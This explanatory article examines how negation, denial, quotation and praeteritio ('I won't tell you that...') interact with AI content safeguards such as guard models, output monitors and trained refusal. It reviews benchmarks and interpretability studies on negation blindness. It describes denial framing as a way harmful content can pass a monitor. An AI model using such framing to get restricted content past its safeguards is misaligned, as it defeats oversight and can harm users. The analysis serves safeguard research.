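# Negation and Denial as a Way Around AI Content Safeguards

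## How negation, denial and hypothetical wording meet a content safeguard

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies that make these chatbots do not want the models to produce some of the text they can write, such as instructions for making a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. A content safeguard is any mechanism that stops a model from writing such text or stops the text from reaching anyone.

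Much of the text a safeguard has to judge mentions something harmful without asserting it or asking for it. A historian may quote a slur, a parent may ask which cleaning products not to mix, and a newspaper may repeat a rumour in order to deny it. The difference between these texts and the ones the safeguard exists to stop is often a small word such as "not" or "if", or a pair of quotation marks. The safeguard has to assess how this affects the rest of the sentence. Sometimes it completely changes what a reader learns, but the difficult cases are those where it changes almost nothing.

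### Where safeguards act

Developers can put a safeguard in the model itself, in front of it or behind it, and many systems have all three.

The safeguard in the model is trained refusal. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the usual way of producing it, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's responses, and the developers adjust the model to write more of the kind people preferred. In a variant, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and the developers train it on the results. The finished model reads the whole conversation so far, and its only decision is the text it writes, which may be an answer, a refusal or some mixture. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the assurance this gives is statistical, because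 the training examples are a sparse sample of a practically unlimited range of conversations. The method does not ensure that the sample covers every combination of "don't", "unless" and "suppose".

In front of the model stands a filter on requests, and behind it a monitor on responses. For both jobs operators commonly use a guard model, a separate classifier that is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, set out formally what a guard does. It takes a set of written safety policies *S* and a text *x*, and returns a label *y* and a category *c*:

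(*y*, *c*) = *G*(*S*, *x*), where *y* is either "safe" or "unsafe"

The category names the policy that the text breaks, or is "not applicable" if the text is safe. For a request filter, *x* is the user's prompt alone. If the label is "unsafe", the system blocks the prompt and returns an automatic refusal. For an output monitor, *x* is the prompt and the model's response, and the label applies to the response. If the response is labelled "unsafe", the system discards it and the model writes another, which goes through the same check. Some operators use a general language model as the monitor, with a prompt that tells it what to look for. This kind of monitor is called an LLM judge.

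The label in this scheme has only two values, so a guard cannot indicate that a text mentions something harmful in order to reject it. The guard must choose one of the two values, and the correct choice depends on *S*, which people write.

### What "not", "if" and quotation marks do

Negation turns a proposition into its opposite, as when "it is raining" becomes "it is not raining". A sentence's polarity is whether it affirms or negates its proposition. The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to, and changing the scope can change the meaning substantially. "I didn't tell Sam to cancel" and "I told Sam not to cancel" use nearly the same words, but Sam received an instruction only in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives two sentences that differ only in word order, so a reader who notices only the word "no" cannot tell them apart.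 "With no job will I be happy" means that the speaker would be unhappy in any job, while "With no job I will be happy" means that the speaker will be happy without one.

Denial is something a speaker does, and it doesn't always coincide with negation. "If the shop isn't open, come home" contains a negation, but the speaker denies nothing. Someone who says "Nonsense!" denies what was just said without using the word "not". Denials also tend to be replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people ordinarily use a negative sentence to reject something that somebody has already raised or might well believe, which is why "My wife is not pregnant" sounds odd if nobody had wondered. Negative sentences also usually carry less information than affirmative ones. For example, learning that Paris isn't the capital of Spain rules out only one city.

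A speaker can also suppose something without asserting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", the speaker asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether it is raining. The clause "it is raining" has the same content as when someone asserts it, but here the speaker doesn't claim it is true. The philosopher Geach (1965) emphasized this point in *Assertion*, crediting it to the logician Gottlob Frege. He also observed that ordinary language has almost no word that marks a clause as asserted, which bears directly on machines that classify text. In writing, the main clue is that the sentence stands by itself rather than inside a longer one. Someone who misses the "if" can therefore mistake the rest for a plain assertion.

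Quotation involves the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Boston is cold" uses the name to talk about a city, whereas "'Boston' has six letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. Quotation marks don't reliably show which of these a speaker is doing. *Notes to Quotation* (Cappelen, Lepore and McKeever, 2023) reproduces a passage by the philosopher Saka, who treats use and mention as a matter of the speaker's intentions and quotation as a matter of grammar, so that a speaker can use and mention the same quoted words at once. People do this whenever they quote a line because they agree with it.

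A disclaimer is a remark that limits the speaker's responsibility for an accompanying statement. In "I'm no doctor, but that ankle looks broken," the speaker still gives the full diagnosis. The disclaimer only gives the listener a reason to trust it a little less.

### Raising a matter by declining to raise it

For more than two thousand years, orators have told audiences things in sentences that claim to deny or withhold them. This device, called apophasis, paralipsis or praeteritio, brings up a subject by denying it or by announcing that one will not bring it up. Snoeck Henkemans (2009), in *Manoeuvring Strategically with Praeteritio*, takes a definition from the *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, an ancient Latin handbook, whose sample orator says he will leave aside his opponent's intemperate boyhood and pass over the reports of his irregular military service. The audience still hears both charges.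 Politicians still use the device. Language Log's *But I was going to say that but now I won't say it* records Donald Trump telling a rally that he had been going to call Bill de Blasio the worst mayor in New York's history, but couldn't say it.

Snoeck Henkemans distinguishes speakers who deny holding a view from speakers who decline to state it. The first group say "I am not saying that he is ignorant" and then, after a "but", say something that amounts to the same. The second group say "I will not tell you that…". They claim only to be withholding the proposition, and everyone may still take for granted that they believe it.

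Her examples also show how closely a false omission can resemble a real one. "I will not bring up the matter of the selection procedure here" is a real omission, because the listener learns only that there is a procedure. If "budget deficit" replaces "selection procedure", a listener who had not heard of any deficit learns that there is one. Similarly, a speaker who says "I will not tell you how Bob lost all his money at the casino" withholds the manner of the loss, if "how" means "in what way", but still reveals the loss. Professing to leave something out can also make it more prominent by drawing attention to it. Richard Nixon's "I am not a crook", which Snoeck Henkemans cites, presupposed an audience that did or could think he was one.

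Part of the explanation is presupposition, the information that a sentence takes for granted. Presuppositions tend to survive when a speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts it after "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts", from which a listener still gathers that somebody stole them. A speaker can cancel that inference by explaining that there was no theft. Some phrases make the inference harder to cancel. Geach holds that anyone who asks whether Jim is aware of *the fact that* his wife is deceiving him has asserted that she is, in the guise of a question.

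Denial framing here means any wording that conveys content while denying it, disowning it or announcing that the speaker will not say it.

### The party on Friday

One harmless proposition, put in five ways, shows how far apart the listener's knowledge and the speaker's commitment can drift.

When a speaker says "The party is on Friday," they vouch for the day, and a listener who trusts them learns it. If the party turns out to be on Saturday, the listener can complain.

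"The party is not on Friday." Here the speaker vouches for the opposite. The listener can cross off one day and has six left, so the plain denial does not disclose the date. (It would if the listener had already narrowed the choice to Friday and Saturday. How much a denial gives away depends on what people know beforehand.)

A speaker who says "Maria said, 'The party is on Friday'" claims only that Maria said this, and can add without contradiction that Maria is always getting dates wrong. But a listener who thinks Maria is reliable will still conclude that the party is on Friday.

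Someone who says "If the party is on Friday, Tom can't come" tells the listener something about Tom's week, and perhaps that they think Friday is possible, but they don't commit to a date for the party.

A listener who hears "I won't tell you that the party is on Friday" would naturally learn that the party is on Friday, just as if the speaker had said so directly. Unlike the "not" in "The party is not on Friday," the "not" in "won't" applies to the telling and leaves the date unchanged. The speaker is still implicitly committed to the party being on Friday.

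That natural reading does not follow strictly from logic. In *Question-Embedding and Factivity*, Egré (2008) concludes that his account of such verbs requires "tell" to be ambiguous. In one sense, telling someone that something is so implies that it is so, and in the other it does not. A speaker using the weaker sense could go on, "I won't tell you that the party is on Friday, because I have no idea when it is", and would have disclosed nothing. Without a continuation like that, most listeners will conclude that the party is on Friday. Saying "I won't tell you *whether* the party is on Friday" would not reveal the day.

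### Two kinds of rule, two kinds of error

Whether a safeguard should stop the sentence about Maria depends on what the safeguard is for. Under a content rule, the decision depends on what information a text conveys, whatever the speaker's attitude to it. Under a stance rule, it depends on whether the speaker endorses what the text mentions. If the hosts are planning a surprise, they want a content rule that forbids anyone to reveal the day. If they simply haven't settled on a day and don't want anyone confirming rumours, a stance rule against vouching for Friday is enough.

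| Sentence | Content rule: do not reveal the day | Stance rule: do not vouch for Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The party is on Friday. | Block | Block |
| The party is not on Friday. | Pass | Pass |
| Maria said, "The party is on Friday." | Block, if Maria is believable | Pass |
| If the party is on Friday, Tom can't come. | Pass | Pass |
| I won't tell you that the party is on Friday. | Block | Unclear |

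The entry is "unclear" because "endorsing" a proposition can mean asserting it or only being committed to it. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that a speaker can become committed to a proposition without asserting it, because asserting also requires presenting the proposition explicitly as true. The speaker who "won't tell you" seems to fit that description. The sentence is allowed under a stance rule that covers only assertions but blocked under one that covers commitments, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between them.

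A stance rule can also block a sentence that a content rule allows. For example, "Gate-crashing is great fun" violates a stance rule against promoting gate-crashing, but a content rule against useful information for gate-crashers would allow it because it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to try.

A safeguard produces a false positive when it flags harmless text and a false negative when it passes harmful text. Trained refusal produces both errors too, and its false positives are refusals of reasonable requests. Operators can trade one error for the other by changing how suspicious a text must look before the classifier flags it, and Ramnauth and colleagues list missed harms and overcautious refusals among the drawbacks of setting that threshold. With denied and quoted text, whether a decision is an error also depends on the rule being applied. Passing the sentence about Maria is a false negative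 under the hosts' content rule but correct under their stance rule.

Researchers disagree about two questions when they study how safeguards handle negated, quoted or hypothetical content. The first is why models sometimes show negation blindness, responding to a negated sentence as if the negation were absent. They may not process the "not" properly, or they may process it well enough but then follow a shortcut, relying on a surface feature, such as an alarming noun or an apologetic opening, that went with the right answer in training. The second question is what the correct verdict on such content is. Error rates cannot settle this, because somebody has to choose a rule before errors can be counted.

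## The case that language models do not reliably process negation

The simplest explanation for negation blindness is that language models never learned to handle negation properly. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) gives the usual reason for expecting this. A language model learns what words mean from the words around them, and "not good" appears in much the same surroundings as "good", so the model may form similar internal representations of phrases with opposite meanings. The standard tests of language understanding did little to expose the problem because they contained few negations, or negations that didn't affect the answer, so a model could score well while ignoring all of them.

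If this explanation is right, it matters for every safeguard described above. Chatbots and LLM judges are language models, and most guard models are language models that developers have trained further to output labels. These safeguards should inherit any trouble the underlying model has with "not", and they should err in both directions. A monitor that misses the "not" would flag a sensible warning like "Do not take these two medicines together" and pass dangerous advice like "You do not need a doctor for chest pain".

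The argument depends on the weakness persisting across generations of models, since developers no longer build safeguards on models from 2020. It also depends on the tests measuring something a safeguard has to do, which is easier to dispute.

### From BERT to GPT-3

BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts missing words in a sentence. Kassner and Schütze (2020) gave it pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and found that it completed both in much the same way. Ettinger (2020) also found that BERT disregarded negation when filling in a gap, according to Tan and Blanco (2026) in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*.

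Models larger than BERT have also handled negation poorly. Truong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they found that the models were insensitive to the presence of negation, did not capture the meanings of negating words, and failed to reason with them. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, unless developers had trained them to follow instructions. Also in 2023, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues compiled about 400,000 true and false sentences of common knowledge for *This is not a Dataset*, roughly two thirds of them containing a negation. They tested the largest open models then available and concluded that the models failed to interpret negation.

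These results are now history, and on their own they reveal little about current safeguards. They matter as the start of a series.

### Picking the sentence that reverses another

Thunder-NUBench is a multiple-choice test of whether a model can tell what a negation applies to. The model is given a sentence and must pick the option that reverses the truth value of the whole sentence. For "The man who owns the car is my neighbour," the right choice is "The man who owns the car is not my neighbour." One wrong option negates only the relative clause, as in "The man who does not own the car is my neighbour," which So and colleagues call local negation. Another is incompatible with the original but contains no negation, such as "The man who owns the car lives abroad." The last is a paraphrase, such as "The car's owner lives next door to me."

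For sentences with several clauses, So and colleagues define the correct negation by rules from elementary logic:

- Neg(*P* and *Q*) = Neg(*P*) or Neg(*Q*)
- Neg(*P* or *Q*) = Neg(*P*) and Neg(*Q*)
- Neg(if *P*, *Q*) = *P* and Neg(*Q*)

Under the last rule, the negation of "If it rains, the match is off" is "It rains and the match is not off". Many people would answer "If it rains, the match is not off" instead, but that mistake would be weak evidence that they overlook the word "not".

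The test has 1,261 items, and guessing would get a quarter of them right. The models that So and colleagues tested received step-by-step instructions, without worked examples, and answered by choosing a letter. Twenty-seven open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) averaged 52%. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, reached 76%, and the worst did no better than guessing. Closed models did far better, with GPT-4.1 scoring 93.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 91.5%. Eleven people who each answered 50 of the items averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%.

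The better commercial models of 2025 already beat the average person at this task. The wording of the instructions also affected scores. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 90% to 76% when a short definition replaced the step-by-step procedure. The test evidently measures, in part, whether the model has understood which kind of negation So and colleagues want.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, got 49% of the items wrong in the same setting. It chose the local negation in 71% of those errors and the paraphrase in 14%. A model that ignored the request to negate would choose the paraphrase, and Llama did so on only about 7% of all items. This suggests that it usually responded to the request but often accepted a negation in the wrong place. It did worst on sentences with two main clauses, where it chose the option that negated just one of them 56% of the time.

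Misplacing a negation is still a serious error for a safeguard, which has to identify which claim a sentence denies. When a message condemns one act and recommends another, the correct verdict depends on which act the "not" applies to.

*Thunder-KoNUBench* (Jung, So and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean version with 4,784 items and the same four kinds of option, and tests 47 models on it, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between people and small models is much wider here. Ten people averaged 97.6%. The 35 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) averaged about 59% when they chose an option by letter, and about 51% when they were scored on which complete sentence they rated most probable. Within each model family, larger models generally did better, contrary to what Truong and colleagues had found, though scores flattened or dipped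 between 8 and 12 billion parameters.

People found the English version much harder, and the reason is unclear. This may be partly because six of the 11 English participants were highly proficient speakers rather than native or dominant ones. The Korean result is the better evidence that small models do worse than people at this task.

An incidental observation by both teams also supports the pessimistic view. They wrote the standard and local negations by hand because language models often negated the wrong part of the sentence when asked to write them.

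### A benchmark where negation seemed to help

Not all results support this case. *KMMLU* (2024), which introduces a large set of Korean exam-style questions, compared models' scores on questions with and without negation. All six models in the comparison did better on the questions with negation. GPT-4 scored 65.5% on those and 57.9% on the rest.

They did not conclude that negation makes questions easier. In their set, negation was more common in questions that test factual recall, which models find easier than questions about procedures. The mathematics questions, the hardest for most models, included no negations. Because the comparison was between different questions, it could not separate the effect of "not" from the effect of the subject.

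Jung and colleagues corrected the earlier comparison by turning the negated questions into a choice between two answers, then rewriting each as an affirmative question. Average accuracy was 62.8% on the negated versions and 64.6% on the affirmative ones. The earlier advantage on negated questions disappeared, but negation lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Negation lowered accuracy much more in a reading task. In KoBest BoolQ, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". When Jung and colleagues negated the questions, average accuracy fell from 67.2% to 53.7%, not much better than random guessing.

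The result also differs from what would have happened if the models had overlooked every negation. Negating a true-or-false question reverses its right answer, so the models would have been wrong wherever they had been right before, and the average would have dropped to about 33%. Either the models registered many of the negations and mishandled many others, or the negated wording confused them enough that they were often guessing.

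### Naming anything except the answer

The most direct recent evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026). The paper uses polarity pairs, which are two prompts that differ only in whether they contain a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?"

The prompts came from six existing benchmarks: PopQA and RippleEdits for facts about the world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds for reasoning problems, and GQA and PTR for questions about pictures. Yoon and colleagues used grammatical rules to find the part of each question that asks for the answer, and negated it with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". This gave them 126,756 pairs. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to check that each negated question was grammatical, had one clear reading and negated the whole of the original.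 About 17% failed, most often because "never" added an unwanted reference to time. They kept about half of the remaining 105,048 examples for the final test.

They scored each pair in three steps, and only pairs that passed one step went on to the next:

1. *Original accuracy* is the share of all the plain questions that the model answers correctly.
2. *Answer change rate* is the share of those correctly answered questions for which the model gives a different answer once the question is negated.
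3. *Category preservation rate* is the share of those changed answers that are still the right kind of thing.

In the Spanish example, a model that answers the plain question with "Barcelona" fails the first step, and the pair drops out because the model's reply to the negated question would show nothing about negation. If the model answers "Madrid", the pair stays in. Answering "Madrid" again to "What is not the capital of Spain?" then counts against its answer change rate. "Paris" would count as a change and, as a city, would also preserve the category. "Flamenco" would count as a change but fail the last step because it is not a city, even though the answer is literally correct.

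Because of the order of the steps, a model can only repeat an answer it got right, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the repetition.

The test covered eight models, six open and two closed. They repeated the original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of the cases they had first answered correctly. The table covers the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. "Repeated" is 100% minus the answer change rate, and "category kept" is the category preservation rate.

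| Questions from | Luna: repeated | Luna: category kept | Sonnet 5: repeated | Sonnet 5: category kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 44.7% | 92.3% | 33.7% | 98.4% |
| RippleEdits (facts) | 56.4% | 89.5% | 49.0% | 97.0% |
| PhantomWiki (reasoning) | 60.9% | 95.4% | 33.0% | 87.3% |
| SynthWorlds (reasoning) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| GQA (pictures) | 38.6% | 97.5% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
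| PTR (pictures) | 42.9% | 98.4% | 31.4% | 99.4% |
| Average | 52.0% | 95.5% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

Luna answered 52.3% of the plain questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 54.3%. In a batch of 1,000 pairs that matched its averages, Luna would answer 523 plain questions correctly. On the negated versions of those 523, it would give the same answer 272 times and change its answer 251 times, and about 240 of the changed answers would be of the right kind. Sonnet 5 would give the same answer on the negated versions of about 216 of the 543 plain questions it answered correctly.

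Newer commercial models did not always do better. Gemma 3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, had the lowest repetition rate, 37.4%. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest, but it could not process pictures and so skipped the picture questions, on which most of the other models repeated themselves less.

Yoon and colleagues then examined when models repeat their original answer. They measured each open model's confidence in that answer by the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. On average across the six open models, higher confidence went with more repetition. One might expect the opposite, since a model that is confident Madrid is the capital should more easily name another city. The strength and shape of the relationship varied from model to model.

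The models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model might usually say "Paris" when asked what is not a given country's capital, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases where a model's usual answer matched the original answer with cases where it did not. The answer change rate was lower when the two matched in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. A model that answers the question about Spain correctly may therefore just be giving its usual answer, without a good grasp of what "not" excludes.

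GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the questions, judged all the answers and was also one of the models tested, which is not ideal. Three of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts on one model, Gemma 3-12B-IT, and agreed with 98% of the verdicts about repetition, so the basic count is probably sound. If anything, the method may overstate how well the models handle negation, because a model can change its answer without following the "not". For example, if someone has two occupations, a model might name one in reply to the plain question and the other in reply to the negated question.

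### Would a person say "Madrid"?

The repetition rates are striking, but hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain. Unlike most negative sentences, the question is not used to reject something that someone has raised. It has thousands of correct answers, none of them useful. Someone who heard it from a stranger might well assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid".

Yoon and colleagues told the model that filtered their questions not to reject one merely for being unusual in ordinary conversation. They also did not have people answer the questions, so there is no human rate to compare with 52% or 40%. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the repetition comes from failing to process the negation and how much from guessing what the user meant to type.

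Part of their own data suggests that charitable guessing is not the whole story. RippleEdits supplied unfinished sentences in place of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". A model that adds "association football player" has completed a false sentence, and it is harder to excuse that as a polite correction of the user. If charity explained the repetition, there should be less of it here than on the PopQA questions. There was more: 56% against 45% for Luna, and 49% against 34% for Sonnet 5. (A chatbot might still treat the fragment as a clumsy request for the footballer's profession, and the two benchmarks cover different facts, so this isn't decisive.)

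A more basic difficulty is that the task requires a model both to register the "not" and to come up with another answer while the familiar one is readily available. A model could do the first and fail at the second. The results on confidence fit that possibility rather well. The eight models changed their answers in 29% to 63% of cases, and less often when the original answer was strong. If the "not" had no effect, they would have repeated the original answer nearly every time, however confident they were. It seems more likely that the models register the negation but its effect is sometimes too weak to change the answer, which is roughly how Yoon and colleagues explain the results after examining the models' internal workings. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, likewise found components that process negation correctly in models that answer wrongly.

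Which of the two failures matters depends on the safeguard. An output monitor only has to label text that is already written, including any "not" in it, so high repetition rates are weak evidence of trouble for a monitor. They bear more directly on the chatbot itself, which has to produce text while avoiding certain answers it could give. An operator who writes "do not reveal the day of the party" in the chatbot's instructions is relying on it to do something much like naming a city other than Madrid, except that the operator's instruction makes sense.

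### Negation in text that somebody else wrote

The tests closest to a monitor's task give the model a text containing negation and require it to infer what the text implies. Tan and Blanco tested several small models on five negation benchmarks, some closer to this task than others. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.2-3B, the largest model they used, before any extra training.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Accuracy |
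|---|---|---|
| CondaQA | Answer a question about a passage that contains a negation | 58.9% |
| NevIR | Choose which of two documents fits a query, where negation makes the difference | 47.8% |
| ScoNe-NLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, with negations that may or may not matter | 53.4% |
| NMoNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another when both are negated | 48.5% |
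| NeQA | Answer a multiple-choice question that is itself negated | 63.0% |

NeQA has the same drawback as the capital of Spain example, because the negation is in the question. The negated version of KoBest BoolQ has it too, although giving a yes-or-no verdict on a passage is otherwise much like a guard's task. NevIR is closer to that task, since a model has to use a negation to tell two documents apart, and Llama did no better than chance.

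CondaQA is probably the most useful of the five. It takes passages containing a negation and edits each one in three ways. One edit rewords the negation without changing its meaning, another changes what the negation applies to, and the third removes it. It then pairs every version with the same question. A model that responds to the topic but ignores the negation will tend to give the same answer each time, which is right for the reworded passage and often wrong for the other two.

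Llama 3.2-3B produced something close to that pattern. It answered correctly for both the original and the reworded passage 62.5% of the time. When the edit changed the scope of the negation, it got both right only 30% of the time, and slightly less often when the edit removed the negation. It answered correctly for all versions of a passage only 14.8% of the time. The text is ordinary and the task doesn't require thinking up an alternative, yet the model still often fails to adjust its answer when a negation moves or disappears. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a much older model, had nearly the same pattern of results.

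This result supports the pessimistic view better than the evidence about capital cities does, though it comes from a model with only 3 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 did well on Thunder-NUBench, which is a reason not to assume that the largest chatbots would score the same. But guard models are usually small, so a weakness confined to small models would still matter for safeguards.

Errors in processing negation would matter often because negation is common. Tan and Blanco cite counts in which more than a quarter of the sentences in English books and conversations contain a negation. Many of these do not use the word "not" but negate with prefixes and suffixes ("unable", "careless"), verbs such as "deny" and "forbid", or phrases such as "no longer". On CondaQA, Llama 3.2-3B scored 56% where the negation was a prefix or suffix, 61% where it was a single word and 68% where it was a phrase. *Benchmarking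 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* makes a sharper comparison by expressing identical content once with a negating prefix and once with "not". Accuracy differed greatly between the two. A model that processed negation reliably would not be so sensitive to its form, and an operator who tests a monitor only on sentences with "not" may get a misleading idea of how it handles other negations.

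Even CondaQA differs from a guard's task. Its questions are about what a passage implies, so the negation often decides the answer. A guard applies a written policy, and under a content rule the topic alone may determine the label. A guard could therefore misread a negation and still return the right label. It could also read the negation correctly but return the wrong label because it gave more weight to an alarming noun.

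## The case that models represent negation but shortcuts override it

A model can register a "not" and still give the wrong answer if a stronger influence inside it favors that answer. Training ties "amphibian" closely to "frog", for example, and that association could outweigh a correct reading of "not an amphibian". On this view, negation blindness occurs because other influences often override the "not", whereas on the simpler view the model hardly registers the "not" in the first place.

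Benchmark scores can't show which view is right, because both predict that models will give wrong answers. Several teams have therefore looked inside open models for representations of the negation and altered what they found to see whether the answers change.

The models they examined compute each next word in a few dozen stages called layers. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word). A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

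### The right direction, the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues compiled 162 questions and phrased each in four ways, which gave them 648 polarity pairs, each made up of a plain prompt and a negated one. In one pair, the plain prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is", with the answer "frog", and the negated prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is", with the answer "dog". They tested six base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions, with around 7 billion parameters each.

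For any prompt *P* in this pair, let

Δ(*P*) = logit of "dog" − logit of "frog"

Zhou and colleagues used this difference to define two measures:

- *Negative accuracy* is the share of pairs in which Δ(negated prompt) > 0, so that the right answer beats the wrong one.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(plain prompt), so that the "not" shifts the scores towards the right answer, by however little.

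Some invented scores show how a model can pass one test and fail the other.

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Adding "not" raises Δ from −6 to −1, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But Δ is still below zero, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a Δ of −6 means "frog" is about 400 times as probable as "dog", while a Δ of −1 means it is less than three times as probable.

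The real models behaved much like this. All six answered more than 91% of the plain prompts correctly. The last column of the next table gives the result of an experiment described below.

| Model | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
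| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

For Llama 3.1, the difference between the two measures means that in at least 47% of the pairs, the "not" moved the scores in the right direction but the wrong answer still scored higher.

A sensitivity of 97% shows that the "not" has some effect, but not how large the effect is, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen answer tokens, and the average shift never matched the one for the real answers.

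An accuracy near 50% might also mean that the models were guessing. To check this, Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. The model was sensitive to negation from early in training, but its accuracy on negated prompts plunged early on, then partly recovered and levelled off. Guessing wouldn't produce a plunge, so the pattern suggests that the model learned early to favour whatever answer usually goes with the topic.

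### Switching off late attention

If an association outweighs the negation, disabling whatever carries the association should improve the answers. Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention heads in the later layers carry it. An attention head with nothing useful to retrieve tends to attend to the first token, which only marks the start of the text. Zhou and colleagues used this default to disable the heads. From a chosen layer onwards, they allowed attention only to the current position and the first token, so the heads could not bring in anything from the rest of the prompt. The earlier layers worked as usual.

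In Llama 3.1, disabling attention from layer 17 of 32 onwards raised negative accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. If late attention helped the model apply the "not", accuracy should have fallen. Accuracy on the plain prompts had already nearly reached its normal level by that layer. Disabling attention from some layer past the midpoint also helped each of the other five models.

This is good evidence that a shortcut exists, because removing parts of a model should not reveal an ability to process negation that the model lacked. It is weaker evidence that shortcuts explain most of the errors. Llama still got 32% of the negated prompts wrong, a net reduction in errors of about a third, and the reduction for the two Qwen models was under a fifth. These results are also for the best layer in each model, which Zhou and colleagues identified using the same prompts, so they somewhat overstate the effect.

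### What "not gas" turns into

The same experiments show where Llama processes the negation. Information about "not" reaches the position of the negated phrase within the first few layers, and by layer 4 a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state there whether the phrase was negated. Negative accuracy dropped sharply when attention was disabled only around layer 14 but improved when it was disabled only around layer 17, so the helpful and harmful attention heads are only a few layers apart.

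The useful heads might work in two ways. A model asked for something that is not a gas could retrieve substances in general and then lower the scores of the gases, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could work out what "not a gas" means and raise the scores of solids and liquids, which they call construction.

To find out which, they converted the output of the middle attention layers directly into token scores. For "not gas" these layers promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". Another language model checked the ten most promoted tokens at each of nine layers, and in more than 80% of the examples it found a token related to the negated phrase as a whole. It found signs of suppression among the most demoted tokens in just over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both construction and suppression but rely more on construction.

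The 80% figure comes from a generous test, since one related token among 90 was enough to pass. But the examples are hard to explain if the model treats "not gas" as "gas".

### A correction that is too weak

Yoon and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind negation in models already trained to follow instructions, mainly Gemma 3-12B-IT. They started with questions the model handled well, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which it answered with "Paris". Information about the "not" passed mostly through the words "the capital of" to the end of the prompt, where it shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was about. They call this shift the negation signal. When they subtracted the average shift, the model went back to the answer it gives without the "not" in up to 48.6% of cases.

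In the later layers, the signal made some attention heads draw less on the word "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". It made others draw more on "the capital of", so the answer was still a city. It also led certain feed-forward neurons to promote a default alternative, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which city the question ruled out. This would explain why the models failed more often when their usual answer was the one to avoid.

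The same changes occurred when the model failed, but they were smaller. In one important head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it. In cases where Gemma repeated its answer, Yoon and colleagues then doubled the changes that negation had caused in 256 selected neurons. The share of repeated answers fell from 100% to 58.6%. So in many of these failures, the correction was present but too weak.

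They also suggest that the correction fails when the original answer has unusually strong support, but the evidence for this is mixed. Models do repeat confident answers more often. But when Yoon and colleagues measured how strongly the selected attention heads supported the original answer in the plain prompt, they found no more support in failures than in successes.

The negation signal was also much harder to demonstrate in some models than in others. Subtracting the signal at one fixed layer raised the rate of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3-12B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B, but barely changed it in Llama 3.1-8B. Llama responded more at an earlier layer, so the choice of layer explains part of the difference.

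### Where the two accounts differ

Both teams found that the "not" reaches the layers that choose the answer, and that models fail when its effect there is too small. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to a separate shortcut that overrides a working mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the mechanism itself, which may be too weak or may favour the wrong candidate.

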